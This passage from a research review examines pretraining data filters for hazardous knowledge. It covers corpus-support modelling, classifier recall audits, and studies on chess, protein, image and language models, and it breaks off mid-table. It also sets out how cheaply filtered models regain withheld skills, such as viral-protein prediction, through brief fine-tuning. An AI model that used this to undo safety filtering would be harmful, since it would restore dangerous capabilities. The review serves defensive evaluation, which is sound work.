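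The corpus helped less with other skills. Marosi and Antal also trained models on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters and uses a digit to mark where a ring closes. A model trained with those digits left out of the loss gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Judged by that probability, it had learned nothing about closing rings, but the probability was 0.36 two training steps after the digits were returned to the loss.

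### Corpus support

These results can be put into a formula. The odds of a legal reply are its probability divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king under attack. Let odds(1) be the odds in a model trained on all of the skill's examples, odds(0) the odds in a model trained on none, and f the fraction kept. Marosi and Antal assume that the model predicts by averaging over training positions that look alike to it, with the skill's own examples counting in proportion to f. Those examples never leave the king under attack, so all the probability of an illegal move comes from the rest of the corpus. It follows that

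odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

They then define corpus support, τ, by

τ / (1 + τ) = odds(0) / odds(1).

Corpus support is what the rest of the corpus contributes, in units of what the skill's own examples add. If τ is 0.15, the other text contributes 15% as much as the full set of examples does. Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives the change in the log odds caused by withholding examples:

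ln odds(f) − ln odds(1) = ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)].

A developer can get τ from two models, one trained on all the examples and one trained on none of them, and then predict the result for any fraction in between without fitting anything.

The formula predicted the effects very well in chess. Across 15 models with 9.7 million parameters, the typical error was 0.039 logits (the unit of log odds), while the effects ranged from about 0.2 to 1.3. The error was 0.089 for models with 64 million parameters, with as little as 1% of the replies kept. The formula also worked for 7-billion-parameter models trained on web text with 30% of the statements of countries' capitals. The error there was 0.14 logits, smaller than the 0.31 difference between two models that differed only in their random starting point and data order.

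The unfitted formula did badly elsewhere, missing by 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five skills in molecular strings, the board game Othello and web text, and by 1.7 for matching nested brackets. It underestimated how much filtering would reduce performance on three skills that the untaught model couldn't perform at all. Fitting two parameters reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42. The general shape of the relation may therefore hold widely, but a developer can't assume that τ alone will give accurate predictions for a new subject.

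Corpus support also changes during training. In chess it fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 to about 0.015 at 1.85, and didn't depend on model size. The untaught model got better at answering checks over that range, but the taught model improved much faster. This would explain why Rathi and Radford found that filters impaired larger models more, and it fits their finding that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to catch up.

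Some of the corpus support comes from closely related text. Marosi and Antal stopped training on positions in which the king isn't in check but a careless move would expose it, and corpus support for answering checks fell by 63%. Dropping random groups of positions reduced it by 19% or 33%, roughly the share of positions dropped. A developer could likewise lower the corpus support for a hazard by also filtering neighboring subjects, but the model would lose harmless abilities in those subjects.

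### What corpus support implies for missed text

Marosi and Antal did not study classifier errors, but their formula can be applied to them. For a rare hazard, a filter's residual share f is close to its miss rate. Compared with a perfect filter, a leak of f raises the log odds of the skill by

ln[(f + τ) / τ] = ln(1 + f/τ).

The table uses the two chess values of τ, the larger from early in training and the smaller from a better model.

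| Share of hazardous text leaked | Rise in log odds, τ = 0.15 | Rise in log odds, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| 100% (no filter) | 2.04 | 4.21 |

A leak as large as τ doubles the odds. In the weaker model, a 2% leak raises the odds by only 13%, so a developer who spent heavily to catch the last 2% would gain almost nothing. In the better model, the same leak multiplies the odds by 2.3 and undoes about a fifth of the filter's effect on the log odds.

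The view that labels are only part of the problem is most convincing for weak models. As a model improves, the examples of the skill in its training data matter more than the rest of the corpus, so each example that the classifier misses matters more too. Filtering neighboring subjects lowers τ, which makes the model worse at the skill but also more sensitive to missed examples.

These figures describe a single chess position. When Marosi and Antal pooled all the positions, the changes were about 0.6 times as large. The calculation also assumes that the missed text is a random sample of the hazardous text. Nobody has measured τ for a dangerous subject. When Marosi and Antal removed whole games instead of single replies, leaving the same share of checks, the delay was 78% to 87% as long, so a document filter may achieve a little less than the formula implies.

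A further chess experiment shows why it matters what kind of text leaks. The smallest model that had never seen a check was trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The share of its probability on legal replies rose from 57% to 90% when a knight gave check, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. A leak about one technique may therefore teach a model little beyond that technique.

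### How cheaply a withheld skill returns

If a model already has most of what a skill requires, someone who obtains the missing examples needs very few of them to teach it the rest. Marosi and Antal put the replies to check back into the loss at various points in training and counted the tokens needed to reach a fixed level of skill. The most advanced checkpoints needed at most 0.1% to 0.8% of the tokens that a new model would need. Including the warm-up steps before the replies returned raised the figure to between 3% and 7.5%.

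Much of the saving in tokens came from the partly trained models' knowledge of chess, not just from a general ability to learn quickly. The evidence comes from a control rule, which was made by scrambling the names of the moves in every reply to check. This rule was as hard for a new model to learn as the real one, but the partly trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the real rule.

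The untaught model needed much less training to reach the target level of skill as the models improved. Once a normally trained model with the same background loss was one logit above the target, each further logit reduced the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in molecular strings. The untaught model's own score was a poor guide to how much training it needed. Among models that scored close to the floor, ranking pairs by score gave the right order 53% of the time, little better than chance, while ranking them by the normally trained model's distance from the target in logits gave the right order 85% of the time. Two filtered models could therefore both fail a test of dangerous knowledge even though one needed far less training than the other to regain it.

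When the capitals were reintroduced at the fourth of six checkpoints, the two 7-billion-parameter models regained them with 15% to 22% of the tokens that a new model needed. At the last checkpoint, they needed 1% to 2%. From the three earliest checkpoints, neither model regained them within the budget, which was about 35% of the tokens a new model needed.

The test closest to a real filter removed documents about the programming language Rust until 3% of their usual share was left. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. When training resumed on ordinary text, the filtered model closed half of this gap after 9.4 million tokens, of which only about 21,000 (0.2%) were Rust. An unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens from the start of training to reach the same accuracy.

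The ability to write working code took much longer to recover. When prediction accuracy had recovered, 18% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model reached only 20% after 126 million tokens and 37% after 500 million tokens, an amount equal to 13% of its original training. The attack was also inefficient, because only about 1.1 million of those 500 million tokens were Rust. If an attacker needs the model to do a task and not just recognize its vocabulary, a quick recovery in prediction accuracy overstates how quickly the danger returns.

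These 7-billion-parameter models were very undertrained, with fewer than 4 billion training tokens when the usual ratio calls for about 140 billion. If the trend continues as training progresses, fully trained models would regain withheld skills from an even smaller share of the data.

### Images from models trained on "safe" data

Image generators offer a different test of whether removing every flagged example removes the ability. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on image sets with different numbers of images that a safety classifier had flagged as violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to elicit unsafe images, and used the classifier to judge the results.

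| Flagged images in the training data | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every flagged image from the original data reduced unsafe output by only about a fifth. On harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1% of the time. Tripling the model's size hardly changed the results.

One possible explanation is that the classifier missed some unsafe images. Three other classifiers checked the 7.85 million images it had passed, and at least two of the three flagged 1.0% of them. Friedrich and colleagues call this far too little to explain the unsafe output. Their own results weaken that argument, because they show that small amounts of unsafe data have large effects. The flagged images number about 80,000, nearly as many as the 96,000 that the first classifier had removed, and putting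 those 96,000 back raised unsafe output by four percentage points.

Retraining gives better evidence. Discarding every image that any of the four classifiers had flagged removed another 14.7% of the supposedly safe set, and a new model trained on the rest still produced unsafe images 13.6% of the time, down from 16.6%. Part of that drop may come from the smaller dataset. When the two training sets were the same size, the rate was 13.8% with the four-classifier filter and 15.3% with the single-classifier filter. Missed images therefore seem to account for between 1.5 and 3 percentage points of the original rate, unless all four classifiers miss the same unsafe images.

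Most of the training images came from other image generators, which might have passed on unusual features. But a model trained on 1.5 million real web images, filtered with the first classifier, did worse, at 23.1%.

Some of the remaining ability comes from the text encoder, the network that processes prompts for the image model. It was trained earlier on other data, so the filter did not affect it. Replacing it with an encoder trained to avoid unsafe concepts cut the rate of unsafe images from 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues also looked for a single direction in the encoder's output that carried unsafe meaning, but deleting the one they found did not lower the rate. They conclude, by eliminating other explanations rather than by direct observation, that the image model itself combines harmless elements into unsafe images.

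Output of nudity and sexual images rose and fell with the amount of such content in the training data, but output of hateful images and images of self-harm did not. A model has to have seen nudity to draw it well, whereas a humiliating scene can consist of ordinary people and objects. Filtering should therefore work best on hazards that, like nudity, depend on details found only in the filtered images. Fine-tuning the fully filtered model on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures raised its unsafe output to 25.3%, perhaps because it became better at drawing in general.

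### Protein models filtered by database labels

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study by Maiwald and colleagues that tested filtering on protein language models, where labels are nearly perfect. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. Scientific databases already record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could remove all viral proteins without a text classifier. Their strictest filter also removed non-viral proteins whose sequences were very similar to viral ones. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens.

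Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins at every size and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. In one test, models ranked mutations by how much they affect a protein, and the score was the correlation between that ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose equally with and without filtering.

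The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the viral score by 0.124 overall, but by 0.342 for the family that includes HIV and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Scores generally fell most for the families that the unfiltered models handled best. Even a perfect filter can remove little capability for a virus that the unfiltered model already understands poorly.

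Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. The models matched the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model at predicting viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours of training on one H100 data-center chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. They regained the ability to rank mutations in less than a third of the 20 hours. These costs exclude the work of finding the sequences, most of which are public.

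An attacker might be able to recover part of the ability without the withheld data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead.

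Evidence from a deployed model also suggests that perfect labels would not be enough. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Scale, an AI data company that worked with two universities and two safety organizations, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such filtered models and that common techniques can recover it. However, there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with, so it's hard to tell how much knowledge the filter removed.

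### Delay and added cost

Defenders of filtering can accept nearly all of this. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filtering of biological models as a way to slow or deter adversaries without stopping them outright. A delay gives other people time to prepare defenses, and an attacker who has to assemble a dataset and run a fine-tuning job can fail at either step. GovAI also warns that language models can now help people strip the safeguards from open biological models, so a lack of fine-tuning skill is less of an obstacle.

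A price of $80 will not stop anyone who has the data and knows how to use it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. But *Deep Ignorance* reports that this attack left the filtered models well below the unfiltered one, so it did not fully restore the capability. The paper also presents filtering as one of several layers of defense, and concedes that none of the defenses it studied withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with hazardous documents in the prompt.

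The studies disagree about whether restoring a capability gets harder as models grow. For the protein models, both the cost and the share of the training data needed went up with size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for language models. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define success. Maiwald and colleagues required a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one of the same size, and that target rises as models grow. In most of their experiments, Marosi and Antal measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of skill, which fell as models progressed. A fixed level is the better measure of danger, since an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not it matches an unfiltered one.

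Filtering does have a clear advantage over removing a skill afterwards. In chess, Marosi and Antal compared models that had never learned to answer a check with models that had learned it and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the replies stopped counting in the loss. Starting from the same level, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire the skill. Models that had unlearned it through gradient ascent recovered to scores of 0.81 to 0.91 after 12 steps of ordinary training that included no replies to check, while the never-taught models barely improved. The advantage was smaller for molecular strings, at 4 to 11 times, and mostly disappeared for grammar in web text, where the unlearning methods had removed only part of the skill.

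Missed text reduces this advantage. Two chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed only a quarter as much further training to acquire the skill as models that had trained on none. A classifier with 97% recall might therefore seem nearly perfect when the finished model is tested, even though restoring the missing capability would take only a quarter as much further training as it would after perfect filtering.

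## How often real pretraining classifiers are wrong

The calculations so far assume that a filter's recall is known, but few developers publish it. Most published figures come from comparing a classifier's output with another AI model's labels, often on text quite different from a pretraining corpus. The best-known figure, 44% precision at 98% recall, is for a keyword list, not a trained classifier.

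### The published figures

Several studies report only an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A high F1 requires both precision and recall to be high, but it doesn't determine the value of either. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is 100%, where it equals F1/(2 − F1), so an F1 of 0.894 is compatible with any recall from 81% to 100%. In the table, "≥" marks a limit calculated this way. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters with each other, without correct labels to test them against, so the last row has no error rates.

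| Filter | Hazard | Unit | Test text and source of labels | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, term list | Dual-use biology | Document | Papers sorted by experts, plus rewritten versions | Two terms | 58% | 98.0% | 0.73 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, term list | Dual-use biology | Document | The same, plus web pages labeled by Llama 3.3 70B | Two terms | 44% | 98.2% | 0.61 |
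| Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt | Weapons | Document | Synthetic documents, labeled by the question they answer | Not given | ≥92% | ≥92% | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues, small fine-tuned model | Weapons | Document | The same | Not given (0.939 in the final filter) | ≥89% | ≥89% | 0.94 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Token | Educational web pages, labeled with a sparse autoencoder | Highest F1 | ≥81% | ≥81% | 0.894 |
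| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Document | Educational web pages, labeled by Claude Sonnet 4 | Highest F1 | ≥89% | ≥89% | 0.941 |
| Maini and colleagues, two classifiers combined | Any unsafe content | Document | Web pages, labeled by GPT-4o-mini | Score of 1 out of 5 | 39% | 95% | 0.55 |
| Maini and colleagues, two classifiers combined | Any unsafe content | Document | The same | Score of 3 out of 5 | 37% | 87% | 0.52 |
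| Stranisci and Hardmeier, seven filters | Toxic or low-quality text | Sentence or document | Web pages, no labels | Various | – | – | – |

The figures for Maini and colleagues' classifier come from a chart comparing its scores on 3,001 web pages with GPT-4o-mini's. At the higher threshold, recall is 87% in the chart but 75% in the paper's results table. At the lower threshold, the chart and table differ by at most one document.

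Precision and F1 both depend on how common the hazard is in the text. Rathi and Radford report an accuracy of 89% and an F1 of 0.894 for their token classifier, which together imply that about half the test tokens were medical. If the classifier mislabels 11% of medical tokens and 11% of non-medical tokens, its precision on that test is 89%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 67% on a corpus that is one-fifth medical and under 1% on a corpus where the hazard makes up 0.1%. Recall would be 89% in all three cases, provided that the hazardous text was of the same kind.

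A classifier's design can matter more than its size. Rathi and Radford's classifier reads text with a pair of small language models, one working forwards and the other backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. It scored an F1 of 0.877, while ModernBERT-large, a larger general-purpose model, scored 0.812. Making the pair nearly four times larger raised the F1 only to 0.894.

### Inside a two-stage filter

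To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier only on documents that contained two or more terms from a list, about 8% of pretraining documents. To build the list, they had the language model Llama 3.3 70B pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in hazardous papers. Judging from the paper's compute figures, running the classifier on every document would have increased the compute used for filtering from 0.8% of training compute to about 3%.

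The classifier can clear a document that the term list flagged, but it never sees a document that the list let through. If the list catches a share r₁ of the hazardous documents, and the classifier flags a share r₂ of those that reach it, then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂.

If the list catches 98% of hazardous documents (r₁) and the classifier catches 95% of those (r₂), the whole filter catches 93.1%. Testing only the classifier, on documents that the list had passed to it, would show a recall of 95%. The result would be the same if the list caught only 80% of hazardous documents, even though the whole filter would catch 76%.

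The 44% precision and 98% recall are for the term list used alone, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. Shilov and colleagues report the numbers correctly but attribute them to a "hazardous biology classifier" that removed over 8% of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues added a trained classifier to reduce false alarms, and they acknowledge that it also increases misses. In describing it, they give its threshold and training settings but not its precision or recall. The term list's results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a trained classifier can be, although critics cite them to show that classifiers are inaccurate.

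Even for the term list, the 98% recall applies only to a narrow range of text. The test contained 2,444 hazardous papers, 7,338 versions of such papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, and 1,027 hazardous web pages. The recall figures imply that the list missed about 194 documents whether or not the web pages were included, so it must have caught all of those pages. This was to be expected, because the researchers had taken them from documents that the list had already flagged. The test shows that the list recognizes papers like the ones it was built from, even after rewriting, but not how many hazardous web pages lack the listed terms.

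The same data suggest that precision on the web is much lower than 44%. Llama 3.3 70B classified 8,538 of about 75,000 flagged web pages (11%) as hazardous. If those pages were a random sample of what the list flagged, and the model classified them correctly, about 1% of the pretraining documents, or nearly 4 million, were both hazardous and flagged. The list would then have let through another 80,000 hazardous documents if its recall on web text is 98%, or about 440,000 if its recall is 90%.

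### The comparison at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues tried six methods of finding weapons-related text. The one that needed the least compute counted how often a document used names from a list of dangerous items. Another used FastText, a simple program that classifies text by its single words and pairs of words. A third compared how well two language models predicted a document, one of them specialized in hazardous text. If the specialized model did much better, the document was probably hazardous. The two best methods both used written rules for what counts as harmful. One gave the rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a prompt, and the other fine-tuned a much smaller model on labeled examples.

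The researchers had no labeled documents for the test, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. A version of the model without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. A classifier could score well by telling MMLU answers from WMDP answers, which is much easier than finding a hazardous paragraph in a long web page. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage in judging documents it had written.

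Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model, which scored almost as well. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, perhaps because real documents differ from synthetic ones. The design may also have contributed. If the second step rechecked only what the first had flagged, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter, it could remove false alarms but not catch documents the first step had missed.

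They also combined the small model with the list of dangerous names, so that either could flag a document. This didn't consistently improve the results, which they take as a sign that the small model already caught most documents containing those names. That is some evidence that the model has good recall on real text, but only for hazardous documents that mention a name on the list.

### From labels to dangerous capability

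An F1 score measures how closely a classifier's output matches the labels it is tested against. A classifier with a perfect score could still be a poor filter, because those labels may differ from an expert's judgment, and text on a hazardous topic may not be what teaches a model the hazardous skill.

Most of the labels in the table come from AI models. Rathi and Radford chose the rules for their token labels mostly by looking at examples, and they describe the labels as noisy "in systematic ways". They hoped their classifier would learn the underlying topic and ignore the noise, so they didn't want it to match the labels perfectly. Its 11% error rate counts disagreements with these labels, so it leaves out any mistake that the classifier and the labels share.

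Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the test pages from 0 to 5. They write in one place that GPT-4 labeled the 10,000 examples used to train the classifier, and in another that experts did. The scoring rules measure how suitable a text is for the public. Mild swearing gets one point and unqualified medical advice gets two. Text with no offensive or adult content gets none, so a technical paper on making a virus more infectious could score zero. The classifier's 95% recall is therefore weak evidence of how well it would catch knowledge useful for weapons.

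The researchers compared some models' scores with human judgment and found that the Llama models they tried were much too strict. Llama 3.1 8B gave 4 points to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, because the article joked about the sun as a ball of fire. A small Qwen model flagged kindergarten Christmas worksheets as illegal activity. The final classifier, which takes the higher of two scores, still flagged 26% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini considered safe. It also missed some of the worst pages, giving a score of zero to 2 of the 38 that GPT-4o-mini rated most harmful.

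The closest thing to a test against expert judgment is O'Brien and colleagues' set of research papers, which the experts behind WMDP sorted into hazardous and harmless. The hazardous set includes the papers they had used to write WMDP's questions, and they used keywords to keep papers on similar topics out of the harmless set, rather than reading and judging each paper in a random sample. This probably removed many borderline papers. The rewritten documents also kept the original paper's label, even if the rewriting had removed the hazardous details.

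Experts might also disagree with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cultural bias in content moderation among the obstacles to filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier show that the definition of harm varies between tools that developers have used. They applied three toxicity classifiers to sentences from Common Crawl that mention a named person. Profanity Check flagged only 36% of the sentences that a FastText classifier flagged. They also tried two word lists, one that mostly matched sexual terms and one that matched terms such as "slave" and "married to". All five filters removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men from the same background.

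Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two text-quality filters, and both made text that other filters had flagged as harmful more common in the corpus. The first, trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia, kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of the flagged ones (93.5% according to the paper's main text). The second, trained on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Dividing the flagged rate by the overall rate gives a residual share of about 1.06 for the Wikipedia filter and 1.26 for the Reddit filter.

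None of the figures in the table measures how well the classifier finds the text that gives a model the capability. Rathi and Radford say their classifier detects medical knowledge as a proxy for text that improves medical capability. Some text without obvious medical knowledge may still improve the capability, and some medical text may improve it very little. Rathi and Radford, like Chen and colleagues, suggest selecting text by its influence instead, using methods that estimate how much each training example changes what a model can do.

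For now, the only way to test a label's relevance is to train a model on the filtered text and see what it can do. This shows the combined effect of all the errors, but not the effect of each. In such tests, Rathi and Radford found that classifiers with higher F1 scores made better filters, whereas Chen and colleagues' top-scoring classifier made a worse one. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford's test text came from real web pages similar to those in their training corpus.

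Glarou and Jaggi point out a related problem with their evaluation. They used the same classifier to select the training data and to identify medical web pages for testing the finished models. If the classifier missed some branch of medicine, the model would learn that branch, and the test would not contain it. Their tests on research papers and medical exams partly guard against this but don't cover every branch.

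### Why recall is hard to audit

Precision is easy to check, because a reviewer can read a few hundred flagged documents. Chen and colleagues reviewed flagged samples by hand and found that they matched the content they wanted to remove. Recall is harder to check, because the misses are among the documents the filter kept. If 0.1% of the documents in a corpus are hazardous, a filter with 98% recall misses about one in every 50,000 documents it keeps.

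If a reviewer reads n random kept documents and finds no hazardous ones, the hazardous share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the share is below one in 50,000, the reviewer would have to read 150,000 documents without finding a hazardous one, which would take 12,500 hours at five minutes each. A filter with exactly 98% recall would still usually fail this audit, because a sample that large would contain three misses on average.

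Maini and colleagues could measure recall with 3,001 ordinary web pages because 453 of them, or 15%, counted as unsafe. A sample of that size would contain only about three examples of a hazard that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

An auditor can find more misses by concentrating on documents that scored just below the threshold. The auditor divides the kept documents into bands by score, reads a sample from each band, and estimates the total number of misses as

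M = Σₖ Nₖpₖ,

where Nₖ is the number of documents in band k and pₖ is the hazardous share of the sample from that band. Suppose that 2 million of 400 million kept documents scored just below the threshold. If 20 out of 1,000 sampled documents in that band are hazardous, it contains about 40,000 misses. If another 1,000 documents from the remaining 398 million include none, that larger group could still contain up to 1.2 million. Sampling near the threshold is therefore good at finding doubtful cases, but it can't rule out a large number of confident mistakes.

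In a two-stage filter, the classifier never scores the documents that passed the term list. An auditor could run it on a random sample of them, which would take little compute, or start with documents that contain exactly one listed term. Either method would help measure r₁, which a test of the second stage doesn't measure.

Planted documents give a much more precise estimate. The auditor adds known hazardous documents to the stream before filtering, counts how many the filter catches, and removes the ones it missed before training. If the filter catches 980 out of 1,000, its recall on documents of that kind is between about 97% and 99%. But the result applies only to text that resembles the planted documents, which is a weakness of both Chen and colleagues' synthetic test and O'Brien and colleagues' rewritten papers. A better test would use real documents that experts collect from forums,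 lecture notes, foreign-language sites and other places where the hazard might appear, without using the classifier or its term list to find them.

Another way to estimate a classifier's recall is to run a second detector that works differently. Experts check what the second detector flags, and the estimate is the share of confirmed cases that the first also caught. This assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If both overlook the same kind of text, the estimate will be too high. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, the FastText classifier caught about 44% of the sentences that Profanity Check flagged, but this doesn't measure recall because nobody checked which sentences were really harmful. Friedrich and colleagues ran three more classifiers on the images that their first one had passed, also without expert checks.

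A large language model can do much of the reading, but it also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, in a sample of 5 million it will flag about 50,000 harmless documents and at most 100 harmful ones that the classifier missed. Experts would have to check every flagged document, which is still far less work than reading all 5 million.

### What developers disclose

Public accounts of commercial filters rarely include these figures. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (August 2025) quoted OpenAI's model card for its open-weight model. According to the card, OpenAI filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing an existing filter for weapons-related text. The quoted passage gives no recall or precision. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*,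 said that companies keep pretraining details secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

O'Brien and colleagues criticized OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, for vague public statements. Casper and colleagues add that model cards often omit how much data a filter removed and how much compute it used. They cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, but without those details it is hard to tell why the result differs from successes elsewhere. A weak classifier, a high threshold or a poorly chosen definition of hazardous text could each produce that result.

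The lack of detail extends to other kinds of harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter such text. Some earlier projects released their filtering code, or both filtered and unfiltered versions of their data. More recent reports tend to offer a few general sentences, and the reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a filtering strategy.

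Anthropic's research post by Chen and colleagues is more informative than most because it gives the methods, the test and the final threshold. But it doesn't report precision and recall separately, or how much of the corpus the filter removed. It also describes an experiment, so it doesn't establish the error rate of the filter used for any particular Claude model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes safety filtering during pretraining that removes duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and sensitive personal data, but it gives no error rates. Beam's developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms in future training.

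## How much a model learns from a small amount of leaked data

Some of the best evidence on how much a model learns from leaked text came by accident. For years developers tried to train models only on English text, but their filters let through some text in other languages. More recently, researchers have inserted text into a corpus a known number of times, or removed it, and tested what the model could recall.

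### Foreign text in English corpora

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, removed non-English pages and were surprised that the model could still translate some French. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the corpus, which is 0.025% of the text and about a five-hundredth of the French that earlier researchers had used to build translation systems without translated examples. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, GPT-2 got 11.5 from French into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated examples. It got 5 from English into French, slightly worse than swapping each word for its dictionary equivalent.

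The gap between the two directions reflects how much French each requires. To translate into English, the model has to recognize French words and can rely on its excellent English for the rest. To write French, it needs French grammar, which it had seen little of. A model seems to gain most from a leak when the retained data already supplies most of the skill. Some of the French was also unusually helpful because it was quoted in English pages with a translation alongside. Rathi and Radford cite this case as a reason to filter tokens instead of whole documents.

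Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found non-English text in all six "English" corpora they checked. It made up less than 1% of each corpus, but the amounts ranged from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens. Even C4, a web corpus that a classifier had already filtered for English, contained some. These amounts are estimates, because the classifier Blevins and Zettlemoyer used also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample from a corpus of stories, about a quarter of the lines it labeled non-English were English.

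They then tested models trained on such corpora in more than 50 languages. One task was labeling words by part of speech. The accuracy of a model called RoBERTa in each language correlated with the amount of that language in its training text, at 0.51 to 0.67. For another model, T5, the correlation was only 0.13. RoBERTa also did better than T5 overall, although T5's corpus contained more foreign text in total. The share of foreign text may matter more than the amount, since it was 0.78% for RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5. But T5 also replaced many unfamiliar characters with a blank symbol, which would hurt its performance in any case. Nobody retrained either model without the foreign text, so these results don't establish that the leak caused the differences in accuracy.

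Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model trained on text in many languages. Google had not deliberately added translation examples, but the text contained more than 30 million translated sentence pairs. The researchers trained smaller versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each, removing one kind of text after another and replacing it with other kinds. Translation pairs appeared in 0.5% of the training examples. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

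| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Also without other bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Also without other foreign text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Removing the translation pairs lowered the small model's score by more than half and the large model's by less than a tenth. The last row is more worrying for filtering, because the large model kept 72% of its score even after all detected foreign text was removed, while the small model could hardly translate.

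Briakou and colleagues suggest that either the detector missed some foreign text or the model used similarities between languages that share an alphabet. Both explanations fit the fact that the surviving ability was limited to languages written in Latin script. The filter harmed translation out of English more. With five examples in the prompt, the large model's score on a character-based scale fell from 47.7 to 25.8.

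### How many times a model must see a fact

Almost any French sentence teaches a model a little French, but a fact appears only in text that mentions it, so researchers can count how often a model is exposed to it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, from early in training onward. The number of exposures needed also depends on the model. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far fewer exposures than a 1-billion-parameter model to encode relations such as a country's currency in a simple, regular way.

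Two studies deliberately added text to training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted test questions, invented biographies, chats and book passages into web text, up to 256 times each, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages up to 128 times in 83 billion tokens. The number of copies needed for a model to learn the text depended heavily on the task.

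| Task | Study | Parameters | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a test question seen word for word | Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 1 | Higher accuracy on three tests |
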